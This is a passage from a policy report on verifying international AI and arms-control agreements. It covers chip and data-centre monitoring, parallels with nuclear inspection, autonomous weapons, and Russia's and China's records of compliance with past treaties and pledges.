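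If one party suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which the draft allows up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. Since the United States and China would both be members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would at least look suspicious, and both countries could still use satellites and spies to watch each other. The draft forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites or to conceal things from those satellites.

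Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, but their rule applies from 16 chips. Domestic police could find many small clusters through sales records and raids, which might be enough against private companies but would not be if the government itself was hiding the chips and told the police not to look.

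The draft also allows lighter monitoring of sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, partly because inspectors might learn military secrets there. The drafters worry that treating facilities differently could seem unfair. More seriously, a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those facilities.

Limits on hardware would also fail if better algorithms made the hardware unnecessary, so MIRI would ban research that makes training general-purpose models much more efficient. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large research programme, but a few people working with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. MIRI adds that it is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. In August 2025 it thought this mattered little, because existing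 models didn't obviously seem able to advance such research much. That judgement becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Researchers disagree mainly about how quickly engineers could build the instruments. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful. They describe six largely independent kinds of check: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

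The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the widest range of estimates. Some experts told the board that hardware checks good enough for use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought them impossible. Given this disagreement, a government should not sign a treaty that works only if the optimistic estimate is right.

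More money for instruments also wouldn't solve the hardest part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's, and found that the proposals focus more on controlling chips at known sites than on preventing states from acquiring chips in secret or finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They didn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so practical difficulties may begin earlier.

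For now, a treaty could rely on chip records, satellites, inspectors and informers, and it could allow chips to be switched off if nobody could verify their use. These methods would have a good chance of exposing a training run on 100,000 chips but a poor chance of exposing one on 1,000. Negotiators might therefore do better to start with a limit high enough that they could check compliance, even though it would leave less margin for error than a lower one.

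### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. The agency compares a state's accounts with the nuclear material on site, and uses cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Inspectors could monitor AI chips in much the same way, by recording serial numbers, sealing racks that are meant to stay off, and checking whether the number of chips in a building matches the number that went in.

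*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI that needs thousands of specialised chips could become no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to examine hardware without exposing secrets, and would need to set up a partial system early so that they could extend it quickly in a crisis.

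Nuclear material, unlike AI, gives off radiation that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell some missile types apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such measurements give trained experts an objective standard, and that no similar test can detect an AI system's harmful effects before they appear. Chip counts and FLOP limits avoid this difficulty by measuring computing resources instead of danger, but the connection between the two keeps changing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same from year to year, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year.

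The rules would need constant revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held up since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Recruiting inspectors would also be harder. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

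Nuclear inspectors still cannot fully trust their own instruments either. The host country has to examine a detector before allowing it near a warhead, and could tamper with it then. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that the main safeguard under New START was to check that a neutron detector responded to a known source, and that inspectors did little or no testing for tampering with its software. Many instruments proposed for data centres are far more complicated than a neutron detector, so there would be more places to hide a change.

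Who did the inspecting would probably depend on how many states joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compiled a database of 33 arms-control agreements and found that states used their own inspectors in 95% of the two-party cases, while treaties with many parties relied on an international body about half the time. A US–China agreement would probably begin with American and Chinese inspectors. If many more states joined, they would need a common inspectorate, whose findings could also be harder to dismiss as political.

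States have often left formal challenge inspections unused when a great power protected the suspected violator. The Uppsala researchers therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. This would help when the suspect is an ally of a great power. Inspecting China or Russia themselves would still depend on the government letting the inspectors in.

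### Why autonomous weapons are harder

If a treaty required a person to approve each attack, the same drone could be legal in one software mode and illegal in another. A soldier could change the mode just before launch, so an inspector could count every drone in a warehouse without learning which mode the army would use.

It would be hard to ban software that keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link, because an army that intends to follow the rule could also use it, for example to finish an attack the operator has already approved. A small software update may be enough to let the same drone choose new targets, and an army could send that update to thousands of drones in a day.

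*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that proposals to verify AI rules have concentrated on hardware partly because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Monitoring hardware doesn't help much with drones, because their processors are cheap and have many civilian uses. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification at data centres, expect detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

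One proposal is for each drone or control station to log what the operator saw, when the operator approved the attack and which software version was running. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep such records under a cryptographic seal. An army would give an outside body a short code calculated from the record. If someone later accused the army of an illegal attack, it could produce the full record, and investigators could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the record since.

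The seal shows that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when it was made. An army could also fail to record an attack, and the explosion often destroys the drone's own memory. Even an honest army might refuse to hand over logs during a war, because they would show its enemy how its sensors and tactics worked. Logs would be most useful to a government that wanted to clear itself of a false accusation, or to find out whether its own soldiers were obeying the rule.

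Test records would show how the software behaved before the army adopted it. Many armed forces already test weapons for reliability and review whether they are lawful, so a treaty could require them to keep the results and share a summary. Inspectors could also pick a drone at random, cut its link to the operator on a test range and see whether it went on to choose a target. But a test covers only the software version installed at the time, and software can be written to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that reduced pollution only when they detected an emissions test, and nobody outside the company noticed for years. Regulators could buy those cars and drive them on ordinary roads, whereas inspectors could test a rival's weapons only when the rival chose to present them.

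Investigators can also look for evidence after an attack. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in Libya the year before. It said the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target in any particular attack, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack. By contrast, chemical weapons often leave traces in soil and blood that a laboratory can identify weeks later.

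A pattern of many attacks could reveal more than a single attack. If several hundred drones struck separate moving targets within a minute, and the attacker had only a few dozen operators, it would be hard to believe that a person had approved each strike. A rival could also listen for radio links between drones and operators. Finding none would not prove much, because both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through long optical fibres, which need no radio signal.

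Violations would be easier to detect if the treaty depended less on what happened inside the software. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would draw a somewhat clearer line than a rule about human approval. Investigators could examine a captured drone's warhead, sensors and list of recognised targets to see whether its makers had designed it to attack people or radars. This would work only if the drone survived with its memory intact, and an update could still switch a drone with a general-purpose camera from targeting vehicles to targeting people.

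## Has Russia kept the arms-control treaties it signed?

Where inspectors can see little, as with autonomous weapons, an agreement depends on how states behave when nobody can check. Russia has kept some arms-control treaties for years and secretly broken others, sometimes at the same time. Four treaties illustrate this: the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026.

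Most of the public accusations come from the US State Department, which reports to Congress every year on how other countries keep their agreements. It has access to American intelligence, but it represents Russia's rival and publishes little of its evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows nuclear weapons, made this complaint about the 2020 edition in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. American suspicions have sometimes been wrong. In the 1980s US officials feared that the Soviet Union was breaking a limit on underground nuclear tests, but joint measurements from 1987 onwards showed that it was not. That example comes from *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a generally damning survey of Russia's record by the official then in charge of arms control at the State Department.

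### The secret biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, and to destroy any biological weapons they already have. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

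The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and at about the same time Moscow decided to build a large new one around advances in biotechnology (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than 40 sites across Russia and Kazakhstan.

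Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). Inspections might have corrected the Soviet belief, but they would also have exposed the Soviet programme.

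In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports put the toll at 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true number is unknown, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but could not disprove it until after the Soviet collapse, when the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, also attribute the outbreak to an accidental release from the plant.

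Even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city did not prove a violation. The scale of the Soviet programme became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Thousands of people worked in the programme, but it had been running for more than fifteen years before the first of these defections. An AI treaty that relies on whistleblowers could face a similar delay.

President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's facilities. They visited some civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, largely over access to military laboratories, and Russia has never opened its own.

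The US government now says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme, kept developing it and can produce biological weapons today (U.S. Department of State, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, 2025). The published evidence does not fully support this conclusion. It includes expensive renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, annual declarations that report "nothing new to declare", and a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme. This shows secrecy and the means to make weapons, but a country could renovate a virology institute for defence. Washington was also less certain in the past. Ford recounts that its 2010 assessment found no sign that Russia's research at the time broke the convention, and that in 2020 it said only that it could not confirm the destruction of the old programme. Leitenberg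 and Zilinskas describe the situation as "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", which seems fair.

Russia denies having such a programme and accuses the United States of running one in Ukrainian laboratories. It asked the Security Council to investigate in November 2022, but only China voted with it.

### Could AI check the ban?

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

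He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that software could compare states' annual declarations with public records of budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It might detect that a laboratory had suddenly bought equipment for handling dangerous germs, or that its scientists had stopped publishing. An analyst would then decide whether to ask the government for an explanation.

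People have found secret programmes this way before. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. But he had found only a clue, and a government can ignore questions about one. The software would also have patchy data, because 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations kept them from the public. A system limited to public sources would therefore mostly examine the more open countries. It would have had little to examine in the Soviet Union, which published little and submitted misleading declarations. The convention's parties could try the system without changing the treaty, but they would still have no right to enter a suspicious laboratory.

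### The missile that Russia said was legal

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. The right to inspect ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date.

By 2004, according to Ford, Russia was openly interested in ending or changing the INF Treaty. It had some reason to be, since China, Iran and other countries near its borders were free to build the missiles it had given up. The United States believes that by the mid-2000s Russia was secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and that flight tests began in 2008. American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation a year later. Russia later deployed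 several battalions of the missile.

In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly evaded the treaty. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Each test could look legal, but together they would have let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Coats did not publish the flight data. The Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and NATO endorsed the finding.

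Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch container to journalists and foreign military officers, but they could not determine the missile's range from its container. Russia also made accusations of its own, the most serious being that the American missile-defence site in Romania used launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States said the site lacked the equipment to do so. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and, 16 days later, fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the two systems were different, but the test gave Russia's complaint some technical basis, though that would not make the 9M729 legal.

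The war in Ukraine may have produced stronger evidence of the missile's range. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Both claims come from a country at war with Russia, but if the second is right, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false.

### New START

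New START took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries. The older START treaty therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. New START counted the actual warheads. When American inspectors arrived at a missile base, Russia had to declare how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile to check. Russia couldn't know which one they would pick, so any false declaration risked exposure. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Implementation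 Update* (2012). Together they carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

Until then, the United States had consistently found Russia in compliance. RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III* reports that in May 2021 Russia's foreign ministry said the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. The United States had converted some submarine tubes and bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. The two countries were still exchanging data on their forces in September 2022.

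Inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, saying that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023. The following month Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine and the British and French nuclear arsenals, which the treaty did not cover. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the suspension mostly confirmed what Russia was already doing. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response.

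Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits anyway. It had declared 1,549 warheads in its last data exchange, one below the limit, so even a small change could have put it over. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It also says Russia may at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number, which the United States could not confirm or rule out without inspections.

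New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea to me" but apparently never formally answered it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one instead. Six days later, Russian officials said they would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

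US Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified letting the treaty lapse partly by saying that Russia had violated it for years before 2023. But his own department's earlier reports found no breach before Russia refused inspections in 2022. Rubio also argued that any new treaty must include China. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, replied that Britain and France should then be included too. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The Shenzhen summit in November produced no replacement, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

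### Forty thousand tonnes and a perfume bottle

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of them, the world's largest stock. It destroyed the declared stock partly with foreign money, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Russia finished in September 2017, five years after the final deadline. The United States also missed the deadline and finished in July 2023.

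The inspectors could only watch Russia destroy what it had declared. As early as 1993 the US government drew attention to published claims that Moscow had developed a new kind of nerve agent, now called Novichok. In 2003 and 2005 Washington judged Russia's declarations incomplete. Any party could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none ever has.

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent but did not say who had made it. British police identified three suspects as Russian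 military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin had authorised the attack. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW's own tests confirmed the finding.

Russia denies both poisonings. It says that it destroyed all its chemical weapons, that Britain refused a joint investigation, and that other countries have also studied Novichok agents. The last claim is true, so chemical analysis alone could not show who was responsible. But the case against Russia also rests on camera footage and travel records from Salisbury, and Russia has offered no convincing explanation of either.

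Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats over the Salisbury attack and later imposed sanctions. In 2019 the convention's parties, including Russia, added Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denied.

### Inspection or self-interest?

In these cases, Moscow complied better when inspectors could look closely and when the limits suited it. The table shows the two conditions separately and splits a treaty into more than one entry where either condition changed.

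| Obligation | Could inspectors check? | Did it suit Moscow? | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up biological weapons, 1975–1992 | No | No | Ran a large secret programme |
| Destroy INF missiles, 1988–1991 | Yes | Yes | Destroyed them |
| Build no new INF missiles, after 2001 | No | No | Built and deployed one, on the US evidence |
| Keep New START limits, 2011–2020 | Yes | Yes | Kept them |
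| Keep New START limits, 2023–2026 | No | Yes | Stayed close to them, as far as anyone could tell |
| Destroy declared chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Destroyed them, late |
| Keep no other chemical weapons | Only by a challenge nobody made | No | Kept some, on the evidence of the poisonings |

Ford offers another explanation, that Moscow cheats when its relations with Washington are bad. This fits the improvement in compliance in the late 1980s and the decline under Putin. But it does not explain why, in the years after it annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia complied with New START while deploying a missile that broke the INF Treaty. The treaties differed in their inspections and in how much Russia wanted the limits. New START gave Russia equality with the United States in long-range weapons, whereas the INF Treaty stopped it from matching its neighbours' intermediate-range missiles.

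It is harder to tell which of these differences mattered more, because they nearly always occur together. The exception is New START's last three years, when Russia seems to have roughly kept a limit that suited it with no inspectors present, which suggests that self-interest mattered more. The most useful test would be the opposite case, a closely inspected limit that Moscow wanted to escape. The nearest example is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Russia came to resent its limits on tanks and other heavy weapons, and in 2007 it suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections. Another partial example is the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, even though it was so large that American satellites were bound to find it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and then took the radar down.

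Four treaties are too few to establish a general rule. States may also accept inspectors mainly where they don't plan to cheat, in which case inspection would reflect good intentions more than it caused good behaviour. It is also easy to assume that a limit suited Russia just because Russia kept it. For two of the treaties, there is separate evidence of whether the limits suited Russia. It complained about the INF Treaty before anyone accused it of cheating, and it offered to prolong New START's limits. The chemical weapons case shows most clearly what inspectors contribute, because they could confirm the destruction of 40,000 tonnes of declared weapons but not the absence of a few grams elsewhere.

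### Does Soviet conduct still count?

Soviet conduct alone is weak evidence of what Russia would do today. The Soviet Union changed within a few years, from lying about Sverdlovsk to letting American inspectors watch it destroy its missiles. Russia has a different constitution and economy, and most of the officials who ran the biological programme have retired or died. But Russia inherited the military laboratories and has kept them closed to outsiders, so there is more continuity there than elsewhere.

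The 9M729 missile and the Novichok poisonings both date from Putin's time in power, so there is reason to distrust Russia even without the Soviet record. The Soviet biological programme is more useful as evidence of how much a closed state can hide, whoever governs it. A large AI data centre would be harder to conceal than Biopreparat was, but programmers writing software that lets drones choose their own targets could work in an ordinary civilian institute, as many of the Soviet weapons scientists did.

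## Has China kept the international commitments it made?

China has never accepted a negotiated limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so it has no record comparable with Russia's under New START. It has roughly 600 warheads, according to most outside estimates, and refuses to discuss a ceiling while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. China has joined the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The US State Department has raised doubts about whether Chinese research complies with them, but has published nothing as strong as the evidence against Russia in the Novichok poisonings.

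Evidence about Chinese promises therefore comes mostly from other fields, and it applies imperfectly to AI. Giving up a cheap industrial gas is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a weapon. But private companies make the gas, just as they build most AI models, so the case tests whether Beijing can make Chinese companies keep its promises, which the Russian cases did not.

| Commitment | Legal force | Who could check | What China did |
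|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking for commercial gain (2015) | Non-binding | Security companies, US intelligence | Intrusions fell, then rose again according to the United States |
| No production of the gas CFC-11 (from 2010) | Binding | Scientists with air-sampling stations downwind | Illegal production grew, then fell |
| World Trade Organization rules (from 2001) | Binding | Trading partners and WTO panels | Usually changed the measure it lost over, sometimes with little effect |
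| Law of the sea (award of 2016) | Binding | An arbitration tribunal, ships, satellites | Rejected the award |

### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, they also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers. The pledge was non-binding but, unlike the Shenzhen understanding, it was written down.

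The text did not cover ordinary spying, so China could still break into the Pentagon's networks, and the United States into a Chinese ministry's, without violating it. To prove a breach, an accuser had to show that someone had stolen business secrets, that the government had ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that the government intended it to benefit companies. The purpose is especially hard to prove. The American security company FireEye pointed out that stolen navigation technology, for example, could be equally useful to an army or a manufacturer, and that outsiders can't tell which one it was stolen for without seeing where the data ends up.

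FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 hacker groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 hit American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

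The decline in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama met, so the pledge can't be its only cause. FireEye suggested several others. Xi was putting military hacking under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit it told the press it was preparing sanctions.

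Some of the hackers may have moved to other targets. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015. One group had apparently switched from attacking American energy companies to attacking Russian diplomats.

FireEye's count is also an indirect measure of compliance. It includes break-ins at government bodies, which the pledge allowed, and misses intruders whom FireEye's tools didn't notice. The hackers' actions inside company networks are more informative. FireEye listed ten sets of corporate break-ins from the months around and after the pledge. In two, the intruders were preparing technical files for removal, but FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave any network. The Chinese government may have restrained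 commercial theft, or FireEye may have interrupted the thieves or failed to see them.

The improvement did not last, according to the US government. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2018) concluded that November that China had not fundamentally changed its practices, and that Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March (quoted in FreightWaves). USTR was building a case for tariffs, so it had a reason to find violations. By its own account, China's commerce ministry had called the investigation behind the report "irresponsible" and "not objective" when it began in 2017. That December, the Justice Department made more specific charges, accusing two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack dozens of technology companies over many years, including after 2015. China denies the charges, and no court has tested them because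 the men are in China.

The most likely explanation is that American pressure produced both the pledge and much of the restraint. If so, the restraint depended on China expecting to be punished for a breach, and the threat of sanctions became less effective once the United States was imposing tariffs on China anyway.

### The banned gas over eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, apart from minor exemptions. Factories had used the gas to make insulating foam. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the global total by measuring the gas in the air, because it lasts for decades and spreads around the world.

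In May 2018, scientists led by NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. They warned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent rise. Undercover investigators soon found some of the likely sources. Traders told them that foam companies in China bought CFC-11 from hidden factories or made their own. The Environmental Investigation Agency called the problem systemic in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production*.

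A second study, in May 2019, used stations in South Korea and on a Japanese island. When polluted air reached the stations, the scientists used wind data to work out where it had come from. They traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

Beijing denied large-scale use of CFC-11 but also acted against illegal producers. In August 2018 the environment ministry promised "zero tolerance", but admitted that the companies usually hid their operations from the authorities (Euronews, 2018). The following May, a ministry centre said that large-scale use was "impossible" because sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's output of foam. Hou's article in the state-run China Daily, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (2019), reports both this statement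 and the results of the ministry's searches. Inspectors had checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them, and destroyed two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas. From 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities had seized 84 tonnes, just over 1% of eastern China's annual excess emissions at the time.

A single company then turned out to have used far more than that. In the summer of 2019 the ministry sent eleven teams to the main provinces for special inspections. On an unannounced visit, inspectors found that Minghe, an insulation company in Zhejiang, had illegally bought 849.5 tonnes, according to Cooling Post. A court sentenced the company's legal representative to ten months in prison, fined the company 700,000 yuan (about $99,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan in profits, China Daily reported. Leaving aside the prison term, a company facing those penalties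 would expect to gain by cheating unless the authorities caught at least two out of three cheats.

Emissions fell anyway. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

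Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of two related chemicals had risen and fallen in the same region, which suggests that CFC-11 was produced there as well as used. They thought publicity and action by Chinese industry and government had perhaps prevented a serious delay to the recovery of the ozone layer. But production seems to have fallen during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have come before the scandal.

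The treaty worked because foreigners could measure the gas without entering China, and because Beijing had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers. Neither official self-reporting nor the ministry's calculations had revealed the problem.

China's record is less clear on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make another refrigerant. In June 2021, China ratified an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that obliges it to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. China also reported generating 19,200 tonnes. If those factories were the only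 source of the estimated emissions, nearly 30% of the HFC-23 they generated escaped, compared with 5% in China's own figures.

Measured and reported emissions of HFC-23 agreed well for two decades, until 2014. For part of that time, foreign buyers of carbon credits paid Chinese factories to destroy the gas, and outside auditors verified it. A gap appeared soon after those payments ended, but Montzka and colleagues don't conclude that their end caused it. Factories may be destroying less than they claim, or there may be an unknown source. Eastern China explains only about 40% of the worldwide gap, and its emissions have fallen since 2019. Several other producers, including India, Russia and the United States, have had no comparable check from air measurements since then.

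### Trade rulings and their substance

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it agreed to have trade disputes decided by judges whose rulings it could not veto. Other members have since filed about fifty cases against it. China has lost most of those that reached a ruling, and it has usually repealed or rewritten the offending measure. In 2014 it lost a case over its export quotas and duties on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and it ended both within about nine months.

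Critics say China's rule changes often make little difference in practice, a pattern the legal scholar Timothy Webster called "paper compliance". In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies. China changed its rules, but the companies waited years for licences. American Express began processing domestic payments in 2020 and Mastercard in 2024.

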